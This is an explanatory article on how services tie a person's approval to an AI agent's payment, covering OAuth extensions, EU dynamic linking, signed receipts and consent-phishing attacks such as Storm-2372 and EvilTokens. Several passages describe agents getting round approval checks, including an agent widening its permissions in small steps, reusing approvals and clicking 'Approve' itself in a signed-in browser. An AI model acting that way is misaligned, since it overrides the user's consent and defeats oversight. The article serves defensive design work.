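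Anthropic's answer is to let software handle most requests. In its auto mode, a model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic tested on people, which strongly supports automatic checks on routine coding commands. A payment is different because an invoice can look normal even when Dana doesn't want to pay it, perhaps because the goods arrived damaged. A model can estimate whether the payment is suspicious, but it can't consent for her. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

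A risk threshold limits approval requests to the decisions that need a person. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that an airline could let customers require confirmation only for flights over $100. Dana's payment service might set a similar limit. If her assistant orders 60 payments a month and 52 are below the limit, she has to review only eight. The service should also cap the total, since 52 small payments can add up to a large sum that nobody has reviewed.

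But thresholds leave out much of what makes a payment risky. A $1,200 payment to a supplier of ten years may need less attention than $90 to a stranger. A bounded grant can account for the recipient as well as the amount. Dana might let the assistant pay Northgate Paper at its usual account, up to $1,500 a month, until the end of June. Anything outside those limits would need her approval. Yan recommends building such rules from past approvals. For example, after a person has approved several messages to the same recipient, the system could offer to allow future messages to that recipient while still asking about new ones.

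Yan's study also shows why the limits need to be specific. "Spending money" covered both an airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass nobody had mentioned. "Allow" would have permitted both and "never" would have blocked both, so it's not surprising that most people chose "ask". They also preferred "ask" for access to private data. Every such action in the study was unnecessary, so "never" would have blocked nothing they needed, but they couldn't have known that when they set the rule. Better categories would help, but some people will probably always want to put off the decision.

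For actions that can be undone, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the person can cancel. This would suit a draft e-mail or a calendar entry, but not Dana's payment, because she might be in a tunnel and unable to cancel before the money is irreversibly sent.

Wider grants also create a problem that Hardt calls incremental consent. In AAuth, a person can approve a *mission*, a description of the work the agent is to do, and the agent can later propose changes to it. An agent could start with a modest mission and widen it in steps, each too small to worry about, until it had permissions the person would have refused at the start. No rule is broken, because the person agrees to every step, but they gradually lose track of how much they have allowed.

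Hardt recommends that each new request show the original mission and every change so far. Changes can also accumulate across a series of separate missions, so a server that shows only the current mission's history will omit some of them.

Suppose Dana first lets the assistant pay Northgate Paper up to $500 a month, then raises the limit to $1,500, and later extends it to every supplier in her accounting software. The assistant now requests permission to pay new suppliers as well. A page that showed only "Also allow payments to new suppliers?" would make this look like a small addition. A better page would show that the assistant could then pay any supplier, including ones she has never dealt with, up to $1,500 a month each without asking her, and that her first approval covered one supplier and $500 a month.

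## How is an approval tied to the action that is carried out?

Dana has read the page, clicked "Pay $1,200.00" and touched her phone's fingerprint sensor. The payment service must now make sure that her approval releases only this payment. A faulty or compromised assistant could try to use the approval for a larger amount or a different account, or to reuse it next week and pay the same invoice twice.

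An OAuth scope such as "payments" can't tie an approval to a specific payment, because it contains no amount and no payee. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell explain in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* that a scope works for permission to read someone's profile but not for permission to send 45 euros to one merchant.

### Paying only from the stored order

An approval is easiest to tie to an action when the company that holds the money also serves the approval page. The payment service stores an order when the assistant first calls the payment tool. The page displays that order, Dana's click changes its status from "waiting" to "approved", and the service pays from the same order. Her approval is a status on that one order, so nobody can attach it to another.

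The order must not change while Dana is reading it. If the assistant could edit it after the page had loaded, she would see $1,200 but approve whatever the order contained when she clicked. To change anything, the assistant should have to create a new order, which needs a new approval.

The AI client sends the payment details again when it retries the call. The service should use them only to check against the stored order, and refuse the call if they differ. It should use the `requestState` string that the client returns only to help find the order, since a client can return a genuine but old string. Model Context Protocol also requires the server to bind each request for input to both the user and the client, so another application that Dana has connected can't use her approval.

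When a different company collects the approval, the payment service has no record of the click, so that company must send it a record that includes the payment details.

### An OAuth request for one payment

Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) add a field named `authorization_details` to OAuth. It holds a list of objects, each describing something the client wants permission to do. Every object has a `type`, which determines what other fields it may contain. If the payment service defined a type for single payments, the request for Dana's invoice might look like this:

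```json
[
  {
    "type": "single_payment",
    "locations": ["https://api.pay.example/payments"],
    "actions": ["initiate"],
    "identifier": "order-88213",
    "amount": "1200.00",
    "currency": "USD",
    "payee": "Northgate Paper",
    "payeeAccount": "0417773290",
    "reference": "Invoice 4471"
  }
]
```

The standard suggests `locations`, `actions` and `identifier` as common fields, and the payment service would define the rest. Here, `identifier` points to the stored order.

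A client can send these details in the authorization code flow, the device grant or CIBA. RAR therefore adds the payee and amount fields that the device grant otherwise lacks.

The authorization server must reject a request that has an unknown type, an unknown field or an invalid value, or that lacks a required field. Suppose the assistant added `"repeat": "monthly"` to the object. If the authorization server ignored the unknown field but copied it into the token, Dana would see a single payment and the payment service might set up a monthly one.

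The AI client also needs to find out which authorization details to request. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a standard error for a service to return when a client's authorization details are insufficient, along with structured help for correcting the request. The payment service could use this error to tell the client that a general token isn't enough for this payment.

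### Keeping the request out of the browser

In the ordinary code flow, the client puts its request in the web address it opens in Dana's browser. Someone who can alter that address can change "1200.00" to "12000.00" before the authorization server receives it. Dana might notice the new amount on the page, but preventing the change is safer. Servers may also log the address, which would expose the supplier's account number.

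Lodderstedt, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Pushed Authorization Requests*, solve both problems by sending the request along a different route:

1. The client sends the whole request directly to the authorization server, without using the browser. If the client has its own credentials, it uses them to authenticate.

2. The server checks the request, stores it and returns a `request_uri`, which is a random reference to the stored copy. The reference typically lasts between 5 and 600 seconds.

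3. The client opens the browser with only its own identifier and the reference in the address.

4. The server looks up the stored request and shows Dana the details.

Altering the reference doesn't alter the payment, because the changed reference won't match a stored request. The server must tie the reference to the client that sent the request and should accept it only once, although it may allow reuse when someone reloads the page. It should also refuse requests that carry the payment details in the address. Otherwise an attacker could remove the reference and put new payment details there.

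The short lifetime suits someone who is already at the screen. If Dana may not respond until late evening, the client has to wait until she opens the link to push the request.

A compromised assistant could still push a request containing a fraudster's account number. The page would show that number and the token would contain it, so the payment service still has to compare the token with its stored order.

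### From the page to the token

If Dana approves, the authorization server issues a token and must make the approved details available to the payment service. It can include them in the token, which it signs, or supply them when the payment service queries the server about the token. An assistant carrying a signed token can't change the amount in it without invalidating the signature.

The approved details may differ from those the client requested. For example, Dana might choose which of the firm's accounts to pay from, and the authorization server would add her choice. The payment service must therefore use the details from the authorization server and ignore the client's version. It checks that these details match the order named in `identifier`, and makes the usual checks on who issued the token, which service it is for and when it expires.

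RAR describes the payment but doesn't limit how often a client can use the token. The sample token in the standard lasts an hour and comes with a refresh token for getting more. If the payment service checked only the payment details, the assistant could present the same token twice in that hour and pass both times, so the service also has to record that it has already paid the order.

A client can also request a scope and authorization details together. The authorization server must then show Dana both, and the token carries both. If the assistant requested the general "payments" scope as well as the $1,200 payment, a service that accepted the scope alone would let the assistant pay anyone. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that each service use only one of the two methods.

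Auth0 supports RAR with CIBA. Its servers pass the details to the approver's phone or browser, and return them with the token after approval. But Auth0 checks only that each object in the details has a permitted type, and leaves the resource server to check the other fields. The standard is stricter, and requires the authorization server to reject invalid contents before anybody sees them. Auth0 also warns developers about a function in its phone software that selects objects of one type. If an app displayed only those objects, Dana could approve parts of the request that she never saw.

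### Dynamic linking in European payments

European payment law already requires providers to tie an approval to its payment, which is called *dynamic linking*. According to the European Banking Authority, when a customer starts an electronic payment remotely, the provider must use strong customer authentication that links the transaction to a specific amount and payee. This authentication requires at least two independent kinds of proof, such as a fingerprint and possession of a phone.

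Under Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of Regulation (EU) 2018/389, the provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The payer's authentication produces a code specific to both. The provider may accept that code only for the original amount and payee, and any change to either invalidates it.

For example, the customer's device might calculate the code from the payment details and a secret key. The bank repeats the calculation with the details of the order it is about to carry out. If someone has changed the account number since the customer approved, the two results differ and the bank refuses the payment. A thief who steals the code can't use it for a transfer to another account.

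The rule doesn't protect against a change made before the customer approves. In Haupert's experiment, the confirmation device displayed the false account number, so a code linked to the displayed details would have been valid for that account.

When a customer approves a batch of payments, the code must be specific to the total amount and to the payees. A batch file may contain thousands of account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority. A single code can cover such a file, because a hash can be computed from a file of any length. But a code based only on the total and the list of payees would still be valid after some changes. If Dana approved $1,200 for Northgate Paper and $300 for a courier, someone could swap the two amounts. A careful service would therefore also base the code on each individual amount.

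The EU is replacing PSD2, the directive on which Article 5 rests. The Council of the EU's *Provisional agreement resulting from interinstitutional negotiations* (2026) contains the compromise text of a directive that would repeal PSD2. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council adopted its position on the new laws on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. At the start of November, Parliament had not yet held its second reading. Article 5 applies until the new rules take effect. The UK has its own version of Article 5, with nearly identical wording, in *Strong Customer Authentication and Common and Secure Methods of Communication*, issued by its financial regulator, the FCA.

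### CHEQ's two signatures

Under the CHEQ draft, the agent sends the payment order as usual, but the signed description that Dana approves travels directly between two servers, so the agent can't alter it. Suppose Dana uses one confirmation server for requests from many different services:

1. The payment service creates an object that describes the payment and signs it. It gives the agent three web addresses, which lead to the confirmation server, the pending request and the eventual result.

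2. Dana's browser opens the confirmation server and passes it the address of the pending request. After she logs in, the confirmation server fetches the signed object from the payment service and displays its contents.

3. If Dana approves, the confirmation server adds its own signature and sends the object back to the payment service. If she refuses, it sends only the refusal.

4. The agent collects the outcome from the result address.

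The payment service can check its own signature on the returned object to confirm that it issued those details. The confirmation server's signature shows that Dana approved them. If anyone changes the account number along the way, the signatures no longer match the object.

The confirmation server attests that Dana approved the action, and Dana signs nothing. A compromised server could therefore attest to an approval she never gave. This is one reason Rosenberg and colleagues call the server a highly trusted part of the system.

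They also require protection against replay, in which an agent reuses an old confirmation. Their sample object has a date but no expiry time or single-use number. The payment service can still enforce single use, because it creates a separate address for each transaction and can close it after one answer. The sample object doesn't name the approver either. The July 2025 version left the format of the signatures undecided, so a later version could add the name there.

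### A passkey signature over the payment

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes that the approver's own device sign the approval, using a passkey challenge calculated from the approval's details. The design uses two hashes, one inside the other:

action hash = SHA-256(payment details)

challenge = SHA-256(action hash, initiator, approver, nonce, expiry and other fields)

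The initiator is the agent that proposed the payment. The *nonce* is a random number used only once. It distinguishes this approval from an earlier one for an identical payment, and must be at least 128 bits long.

Two programs may write the same details with different spacing or in a different order, and each version would have a different hash. Both sides therefore first convert the details to a standard layout, known as canonical form. Dana's payment might become this line:

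```json
{"account":"0417773290","amount":"1200.00","currency":"USD","order":"88213"}
```

Suppose the action hash of this line begins with `5b0e`, an invented value. Someone now changes the last digit of the account number:

```json
{"account":"0417773291","amount":"1200.00","currency":"USD","order":"88213"}
```

Changing even one character of the input gives an unrelated hash, which might begin with `e37a`. Before paying, the service calculates the hash of the order it is about to carry out and compares it with the hash that Dana's device signed. The attacker can alter more of the record to hide the mismatch, but each alteration causes another check to fail:

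| What the attacker changes | Why the service refuses |
|---|---|
| The account number | The payment's hash begins with `e37a`, but the approval contains `5b0e` |
| The action hash in the approval as well | The approval's details no longer produce the challenge that Dana's device signed |
| The challenge in the signed response as well | The signature doesn't verify with Dana's public key |

To get past the last check, the attacker needs a new signature, which requires Dana's device and her fingerprint or PIN.

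The service must use one format for amounts when it calculates the hash. "1200.00" and "1200.0" are the same amount but have different hashes, so without a fixed format the service will refuse genuine payments. Repeated fields are more dangerous. If an order contained two fields named "amount", the page might display the first, $1,200, while the payment system used the second, $12,000. Schrock requires software to reject such orders.

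Schrock's hash also covers the exact version of the firm's approval rules. If the firm decides that payments above $1,000 need two approvers, a signature Dana gave under the old rules doesn't satisfy the new ones.

### Using an approval once

The service can pay twice on one approval, even if the approval matches the payment exactly, because every hash and signature will still be correct the second time.

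In Schrock's design, an approval request ends when the service carries out the action, the approver refuses it, or the time runs out. All three outcomes are final. The service must reject a used nonce if the assistant presents it again, and the assistant can't resubmit a request that Dana has refused.

This is harder to enforce when the service runs on many machines. Suppose the client retries twice quickly and the calls reach two copies of the service. If each copy reads "approved", pays, and only then writes "paid", both will send $1,200. To prevent this, the database must change "approved" to "paying" in a single step that succeeds only if the status is still "approved". The copy that makes the change sends the money, and the other stops because the status is no longer "approved".

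The service can still lose track of whether the money left if the copy that succeeded crashes before it records the result. Retrying the transfer could then pay the supplier twice, while giving up could leave the invoice unpaid. The service should send the order's number with the transfer, so that it can check with the bank whether that order has gone through.

An expiry time limits how long an unused approval remains dangerous. The sample approval in Schrock's draft lasts 15 minutes, and both the signature and the execution must happen within that time. Dana's request stays open until 11 p.m., but the service could also require payment within a few minutes of her approval. By the next morning, the supplier might have cancelled the invoice or a colleague might have paid it another way.

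### What a signed record proves

Suppose an auditor asks next year who approved the payment to Northgate Paper. The payment service can show a row in its database with Dana's name and a timestamp. The auditor has to trust the service, because it could have written or changed that row at any time.

Some cryptographic checks have the same weakness, because anyone who can check a record with a secret key can also forge one. A server can still protect `requestState` with a secret key that it alone holds, since nobody else needs to check the string. For records that outsiders must verify, Schrock requires signatures. The auditor can check a signature with the public key, which can't create new signatures.

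The strength of the record as evidence also depends on who signed it. A signed RAR token proves that the authorization server reported an approval of $1,200 to this account, and CHEQ's second signature proves that the confirmation server reported the same. A passkey signature is stronger evidence because neither the payment service nor the company running the approval system holds the key.

Schrock combines the signature with the payment details and a record that the service used the approval, and calls the result a receipt. An auditor can verify it without contacting the company that ran the approval system. Refusals are signed as well, so Dana could later prove that she said no.

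A valid receipt shows that a key registered under Dana's name signed these exact details, but it doesn't prove that the key was hers. That depends on the directory that links keys to people. A company that controlled the directory could register its own key under her name, so Schrock wants Dana's firm to control it, rather than the company running the approval system.

The receipt records the signed amount, but not what Dana saw on the screen or whether she understood it. If she had kept a copy of a page that showed a different amount, she could challenge the payment by comparing the two.

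A receipt also doesn't show that her key is still valid today, since she may have reported her phone stolen an hour after approving. Even if every receipt is genuine, some payments may have been made without one. Schrock distinguishes systems in which the payment service itself refuses to pay without a valid approval from those in which a separate program stands between the agent and the payment service. Whoever controls that program's code can bypass it. The weakest arrangement only produces receipts for later audit and doesn't block any payments.

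### What is available now

| Method | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rich Authorization Requests | Published internet standard, available in products such as Auth0's |
| Pushed Authorization Requests | Published internet standard |
| Dynamic linking | Law in the EU and the UK |
| MCP's `requestState` | Part of the July 2026 revision |
| Standard errors for insufficient authorization details | Draft |
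| CHEQ's signed object | Expired draft |
| Schrock's passkey approvals and receipts | Draft, due to expire in January 2027 |

Schrock's draft comes from EMILIA Protocol, the company developing the design, and describes what is unfinished. The company has used mathematical models to check the rules against reuse and self-approval, but those models don't cover the link between the passkey challenge and the payment. The existing software doesn't yet implement some of the protections for the key directory. Three programs for checking receipts agree on the published test cases, but all three come from the same project. Another organisation, COSA, announced in July 2026 that it would write an independent version.

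A payment service doesn't need these drafts to store the order, calculate a passkey challenge from it, and refuse to pay anything else. But without a shared receipt format, an auditor checking Dana's signature would need software written for that particular service.

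## How can people be tricked into approving someone else's request?

The checks so far tie an approval to one person and one payment. But a fraudster can start a request and persuade Dana to approve it, which security engineers call *consent phishing*. The victim grants the fraudster access on the real page, whereas ordinary phishing collects a password on a fake one.

Suppose Dana gets an e-mail that appears to come from her payment service. It says her supplier payments will stop tonight unless she confirms the firm's account by entering a short code included in the e-mail. A fraudster got that code by starting a device grant, the OAuth flow in which a person types a code on a second device. Dana opens the service's genuine site, logs in with her passkey, enters the code and allows an application to make payments. The fraudster's computer then collects the token that authorizes those payments.

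The passkey worked correctly but didn't help, because it only ensures that Dana is on the real site. Comparing subject identifiers, which stopped Alice from using Bob's approval, doesn't help either. A device grant starts without a user, so when Dana logs in, the server has no earlier identifier to compare with hers.

Separating a request from its approval makes it possible to trick someone into approving another person's request. In the authorization code flow, Dana's browser carries the request to the server and the answer back, so the client can check that both belong to the same browser. When a request starts on one machine and she approves it on another, the only link between them may be a code or a web address, which anyone can forward.

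### Cross-device consent phishing

Kasselman and colleagues call this attack *cross-device consent phishing*. Their guidance became RFC 10027, a best current practice, in August 2026. They explain that neither device can verify the other, so the person has to judge whether the request on one screen belongs with whatever prompted it. The attacker only has to give the person a false reason for the request and doesn't need to alter it.

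The attack depends on what passes between the devices. In the device grant, the person carries a code to their phone. The RFC gives the example of an attacker who sets up a smart TV, copies the QR code it displays, and e-mails the code to many customers of a streaming service, disguised as a loyalty reward. Anyone who scans the code and approves the request adds the attacker's TV to their account.

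In CIBA, the server contacts the phone directly, so the attacker needs only the victim's identifier. In another of the RFC's examples, a caller claims to work for the victim's bank and warns of fraudulent transactions. The caller triggers several transactions and lets the victim refuse them all. Then the caller says the money must move to a new account for safety and triggers one more transaction, which the victim approves. The amount and payee on the screen may be accurate, and the victim reads them and agrees because the caller gave a convincing reason.

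Some services instead send a code to the phone for the person to type into the first device. With these services, the attacker starts a login, phones the victim while posing as technical support, and asks them to read out the code.

A related attack exploits codes that add a new device to an account. Someone already logged in can often display a QR code for their phone to scan. If an attacker persuades them to send a picture of it, the attacker can scan it and add their own phone to the account. A service that connected new agents by displaying a code would face the same risk.

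### Storm-2372 and EvilTokens

A group called Storm-2372 began using the device grant this way in August 2024, according to Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025). Its targets included governments, defence firms, universities and energy companies on several continents. The group probably first contacted victims through WhatsApp, Signal or Microsoft Teams, posing as a prominent person. It then e-mailed them an invitation to an online meeting. The "meeting ID" in the invitation was a device-grant code, which the victim entered on Microsoft's genuine sign-in page.

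The group used the resulting tokens to search the victims' mail, and used the victims' accounts to send similar invitations to their colleagues. In February 2025, it began making requests in the name of a Microsoft program, which let it register a device under the victim's account. A page that correctly identified the requesting program would therefore have shown the name of a genuine Microsoft product.

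Microsoft found no flaw in its code. In July 2026, it linked Storm-2372 to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. It didn't say how many accounts or organisations the attacks had affected, according to CyberScoop's *Threat researchers spot ‘device code’ phishing attacks targeting Microsoft accounts*.

The largest campaign documented since then appears to be EvilTokens, a service that sold device-code phishing to other criminals. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) says it quickly became one of the leading services of its kind. Customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month, according to IntelFusions' *Microsoft disrupts AI phishing kit that hit 12,000 inboxes* (2026). They got 44 ready-made e-mail themes and an AI assistant that read stolen mail to work out who in a company could move money. Between February and September 2026, the service compromised more than 12,000 inboxes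 at over 10,000 organisations.

EvilTokens also got around the common defence of making codes expire quickly. Its web pages requested a code from Microsoft only when a victim arrived, so the code was always fresh.

In September 2026, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a healthcare security non-profit, used a US lawsuit to shut down the platform. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that British police arrested two men whom Microsoft called alleged operators, and that both are on bail. The operation also seized 50 websites, according to *Microsoft takes down ‘EvilTokens’ hacker service that used AI* (Woollacott, 2026).

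A similar operation in November registered 468 devices to 326 accounts at 305 organisations, according to ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026), which cites research by the security company Huntress. An administrator has to delete the registered device to remove the attacker's access, because resetting the victim's password doesn't remove it.

Microsoft recommends that organisations block the device grant wherever they can and revoke a victim's refresh tokens after an attack. Introducing passkeys isn't enough because it doesn't switch off the device grant, as Huntress' *What is Device Code Phishing?* points out. Microsoft released a ready-made blocking policy in 2025, but it requires a paid feature called Conditional Access. Huntress' *We Need to Talk About Device Code Phishing* reports that around 25% of the people Huntress had seen paying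 for that feature hadn't set it up.

Blocking the device grant can also stop a coding agent from logging in if it uses that grant in a text-only terminal. The organisation then has to provide another login method, such as the authorization code flow in a browser on the developer's own laptop.

### Push bombing and number matching

CIBA lets a server send Dana a prompt when she hasn't done anything. In *push bombing*, an attacker triggers so many prompts that the victim approves one by mistake or to make them stop. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who repeatedly tries to open an administration page while the administrator is asleep. The notifications wake the administrator, who accidentally approves a request while trying to silence the phone.

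In a bulk attack, an attacker with a list of a bank's customers requests one transaction for each customer, so each person gets only one prompt. Most ignore it, but if one in 1,000 approves, a list of 50,000 customers yields 50 approvals.

Rate limits slow both attacks, but the server has to count requests by both recipient and client. A limit for each recipient slows push bombing but misses the bulk attack, which a limit for each client can catch. The limits also need to be low. Auth0's maximum of five requests a minute for one user would still allow 2,400 prompts over an eight-hour night.

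*Number matching* makes accidental approval harder. The login screen displays a number, and the person must type it into the phone app to approve. An administrator woken by an attacker's login attempt can't see that screen, so they don't know the number. The RFC describes a similar check in the opposite direction, in which the server sends a code to the phone and the person enters it on the device that started the request.

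An attacker who is talking to the victim can defeat both methods by telling them the number or asking them for the code. Number matching should therefore work better against push bombing than against someone posing as a bank employee. Kasselman and colleagues classify each mitigation by whether it prevents an attack, disrupts it or helps with recovery, but they don't give a measured success rate for any of them, including code entry.

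Neither method suits Dana on the train, where she has only her phone. The payment service could instead send her fewer prompts. She doesn't need a prompt at 3 a.m. about an invoice due on Monday, so the service could list waiting payments on its site and send one notification each evening. She would still decide on each payment separately. If she refused several in a row, the service could stop accepting orders from that assistant until she had checked it.

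### Which defences suit an agent on a remote server?

Kasselman and colleagues require implementers to assess the risks before building a cross-device flow, and advise them not to build one if they can't reduce those risks enough. They also recommend checking, where possible, that the two devices are near each other, because this stops an attacker from sending codes to people in other places.

That check fails when Dana's assistant runs in a data centre and she is on a train. The two devices are far apart, so her genuine requests would look like an attack. This setup needs other defences.

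| Defence | Does it suit a remote agent? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the devices are close together | No, because they are normally far apart | An attacker can fake a location or network address |
| Require authentication before a request can start | Yes, if the agent proves which account it acts for | A compromised agent can still start requests |
| Accept requests only from registered devices | Yes, if the server has its own cryptographic key | An attacker who controls the server can use its key |
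| Accept requests only from a trusted network | Yes, if the firm controls the network | Other customers of a cloud provider may share the same address range |
| Have the person enter a code on the starting device | No, because nobody is at the server | An attacker can ask the person for the code |
| Limit what each approval allows | Yes, for example to one payment | The attacker still gets that payment |
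| Limit the number of requests | Yes | A targeted attack may need only one |
| Detect misuse and revoke tokens | Yes | The money may already have gone |

Requiring authentication first is probably the most useful of these for Dana's payment. In the RFC's example, a banking application sends a prompt to the customer's phone only after the customer has logged in and tried to make a large payment, so someone who knows only the customer's e-mail address can't trigger a prompt.

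An unattended assistant can't ask Dana to log in before every request, but she can log in once with a passkey when she connects it. The payment service can then accept orders only from clients that present a valid token for her account. The service writes and sends the CIBA request itself, so a fraudster has to get an order accepted before her phone shows anything. This check is weaker than a fresh login, because someone may have taken over the assistant since she connected it.

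A stolen token would also let a fraudster place orders. The service can tie the token to a cryptographic key that stays on the assistant's server, so a copy of the token is useless elsewhere. Kasselman and colleagues note that this mainly prevents attackers from moving or selling tokens. It doesn't help if the fraudster started the flow, because the service then ties the token to the fraudster's key.

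For the initial connection, they prefer passkeys to both CIBA and the device grant. If Dana's passkey is on her phone and she is using a laptop, the laptop displays a QR code. Her phone scans it and sends a Bluetooth signal that the laptop has to receive. If a fraudster sends her a QR code from a distant computer, the sign-in fails because that computer is out of Bluetooth range.

The Bluetooth check only shows that Dana's phone is near the browser, so the assistant can be anywhere. She could therefore connect a remote assistant through the authorization code flow on her laptop, as long as the assistant has a web address where the browser can send the code. If the devices can't use passkeys this way, the RFC recommends CIBA with extra protections.

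The RFC also summarises four formal analyses, in which researchers model a protocol mathematically and try to prove it secure. In 2022, Bauer analysed a login protocol and confirmed an attack in which someone replays a request to a victim. In the model, a component that links the two devices beforehand stopped the attack. Helmschmidt found the same attack in a draft of GNAP, another authorization protocol, and showed that a "careful user" could prevent it.

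The linking component is more reassuring, because it doesn't depend on careful users, who were scarce in Haupert's bank-transfer experiment.

In the other two analyses, Pernpruner and colleagues studied logins that a person approves through a push notification or a QR code. They identified "implicit attacks", in which an attacker tricks a person into approving a login without compromising every factor that protects it. This helps explain why adding another factor may not stop consent phishing, because the victim supplies that factor too.

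### Remembered consent in MCP proxies

Some attacks get past the consent page without persuading Dana of anything. They exploit a consent she gave earlier to a different program.

An *MCP proxy* is an MCP server that gives AI clients access to another company's service. Suppose Dana reaches her accounting software through one. The proxy registered with the accounting company once, so the company sees the same client identifier no matter which AI client is using the proxy. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes how this can go wrong:

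1. Dana connects her chat application through the proxy. The accounting company asks for her consent, and a cookie in her browser records that she has approved the proxy's identifier.

2. A fraudster registers a new AI client with the proxy. The proxy accepts registrations automatically, because it can't know in advance which clients people will use.

3. The fraudster sends Dana a link that starts an authorization flow for the new client. The proxy forwards her browser to the accounting company, which recognises the identifier and the cookie and skips the consent page.

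4. The proxy issues an authorization code for the new client and sends it to the fraudster's return address. The fraudster exchanges the code for a token and can read Dana's purchase orders through the proxy.

PKCE doesn't prevent this attack, because the fraudster started the flow and holds the correct code verifier. The accounting company hasn't broken OAuth's rules by skipping the page, since the client requesting access is the proxy, which Dana did approve.

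Engineers call this a *confused deputy* problem, in which a program with legitimate access uses it for the wrong party. The guidance requires the proxy to get Dana's consent for each AI client before sending her browser to the accounting company. The proxy must also keep a list of the clients she has approved, so that approving the chat application doesn't also approve the fraudster's client.

The proxy's consent page must name the client, list the permissions and show the return address. The proxy must also reject any return address that doesn't exactly match the one the client registered. If the proxy records consent in a cookie, the cookie must identify the client, because recording only that the user has consented would recreate the problem.

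The proxy must also wait for Dana's consent before it sets the cookie that ties the OAuth state value to her browser. If it set the cookie as soon as she arrived, a fraudster could send her straight to the accounting company with a valid state value, and she would never see the proxy's page.

Consent for each client gives Dana a chance to refuse, but the fraudster can still try to trick her by giving the new client the name of her usual chat application. A return address with a web domain is harder to fake, because the fraudster must control that domain to receive the code. The address reveals much less about a client that runs on a laptop, because many such clients use a return address on the user's own computer.

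### AAuth's two answers to forged links

In AAuth, an agent that needs Dana's attention sends her to a web address with a code that identifies its request. A fraudster could send her the code for a different request. Hardt calls this *interaction code misdirection* and suggests two defences.

One defense is for the person server to display the full request, including the agent's identity, the service it would access and the permissions it is requesting. Dana can then refuse a request she didn't start. This is simple to add, but it relies on her noticing that the request isn't hers, and the fraudster has already given her a reason to expect the page.

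AAuth lets the server show Dana more than ordinary OAuth does. Every agent has its own cryptographic identity, so the server can tell Dana's assistant from another copy of the same product and label the unfamiliar one as new. The provider's name and logo help less, because they look the same when a fraudster installs the same product. The fraudster may also be able to choose the device description. If Dana hasn't set up an agent today, the "new agent" label is her best reason to refuse.

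The stronger defence is for the server to contact Dana through a channel set up beforehand, such as an app notification, e-mail or an open session. The server tells the agent only that approval is pending, so the agent has no link to pass on. Hardt writes that this completely eliminates misdirection through an attacker's links, but that holds only if Dana ignores links that arrive any other way. App notifications make this easier than e-mail, because anyone can send her an e-mail that imitates the server's.

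A trusted channel only confirms that the message came from Dana's person server. The server may be passing on a request she doesn't want, whether from a fraudster's agent or from her own assistant after it read a false invoice. She may even find the request more convincing because it arrived through the official app. The server therefore still needs to show the full details, limit the number of requests and make refusing easy.

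The channel is also less useful when an agent first connects. The server can recognise a returning agent and contact its owner, but it usually can't identify a new agent's owner until someone opens the link and authorizes the agent. If Dana approves a fraudster's agent, the server associates it with her, and its later requests can reach her through the trusted channel. Hardt allows an organisation's administrator to authorize agents in advance. Dana's firm could require this and tell staff to refuse any link for adding an agent.

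AAuth also requires each code to have at least 40 bits of randomness, and the server must end the request after a few failed attempts. Five guesses at a 40-bit code would have about a 1 in 220 billion chance of success. This protects Dana's request from a stranger who knows its web address but not its code. It doesn't prevent misdirection, because the fraudster started the request and already has the code.

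## What must be trusted for the two sessions to stay separate?

If Dana's assistant can operate the browser in which she is signed in to the payment service, it can order the $1,200 payment through one channel, open the approval page in the other and click "Pay" itself, whereas a fraudster would need Dana to click. The service would find Dana's cookie, a matching subject identifier and the right order. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) reports that, without a defence, agents in a signed-in test browser completed unauthorized access grants or registrations in all 73 attack runs.

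### Six assumptions

An approval recorded on the page is Dana's own decision, and controls the payment, only if all of the following are true:

1. The agent can't read her cookies. With a copy of the payment service's cookie, an agent could open the approval page on another computer and submit the form as Dana, who would see nothing.

2. The agent can't operate the approval page. An agent that can click in her browser doesn't need to copy the cookie, because the browser attaches it to every request. The random value that protects the form from other websites doesn't help, because the agent submits the real form.

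3. The agent can't write the page's essential text, which here means the amount, the payee and the account. Otherwise Dana might carefully approve a payment that doesn't exist and release a different one.

4. The page's host is honest. A dishonest host could report an approval that Dana never gave. So could an attacker who had broken into an honest one.

5. The payment service enforces the decision itself. If the service relies on the AI client to wait for an answer, a compromised client can go ahead without one, and Dana's refusal has no effect.

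6. No other route leads to the same action. Suppose the service holds payments that arrive through its MCP server but not those that someone enters on its website. An agent with Dana's browser session could use the website and never trigger an approval.

The sixth assumption is easy to overlook because some of the other routes don't look like payments. An agent might raise the limit below which payments need no approval, or register a new phone to receive the prompts. It might also use a forgotten access key issued before the approval page existed.

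In the CHEQ draft by Rosenberg and colleagues, the service requests confirmation when it recognises that a call comes from an agent, for example by the client identifier in the token or by the network address. An agent that works through Dana's own browser may not be identifiable by either, so the service would treat its order as hers without requesting confirmation.

The safer rule is to require approval for the transfer itself, however the order arrives, and for any change to the approval settings. Dana then also has to confirm large payments she enters by hand. European customers already do something similar for many online payments, so the extra step is probably tolerable.

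### Four places to ask

The table applies the six assumptions to four ways of asking Dana for her decision.

| Assumption | Dialog drawn by the AI client | System browser on the same machine | Browser that the agent can operate | Separate phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't read the cookies | Irrelevant, because the dialog doesn't use Dana's session with the service | True if the agent can't reach the browser's stored data | Little help even if true, because the browser sends the cookies with the agent's clicks | True if no agent has access to the phone |
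| The agent can't operate the page | True only if the client's code prevents it | True if the agent can't control the screen, mouse or keyboard | False | True if no agent can control the phone |
| The agent can't write the essential text | True only if the client copies the text from the order | True if the service writes the text and the agent can't alter the page | False if the agent's software can change pages | True if the service writes the text |
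| The host is honest | The host is the AI client | Depends on the host | Depends on the host | Depends on the host |
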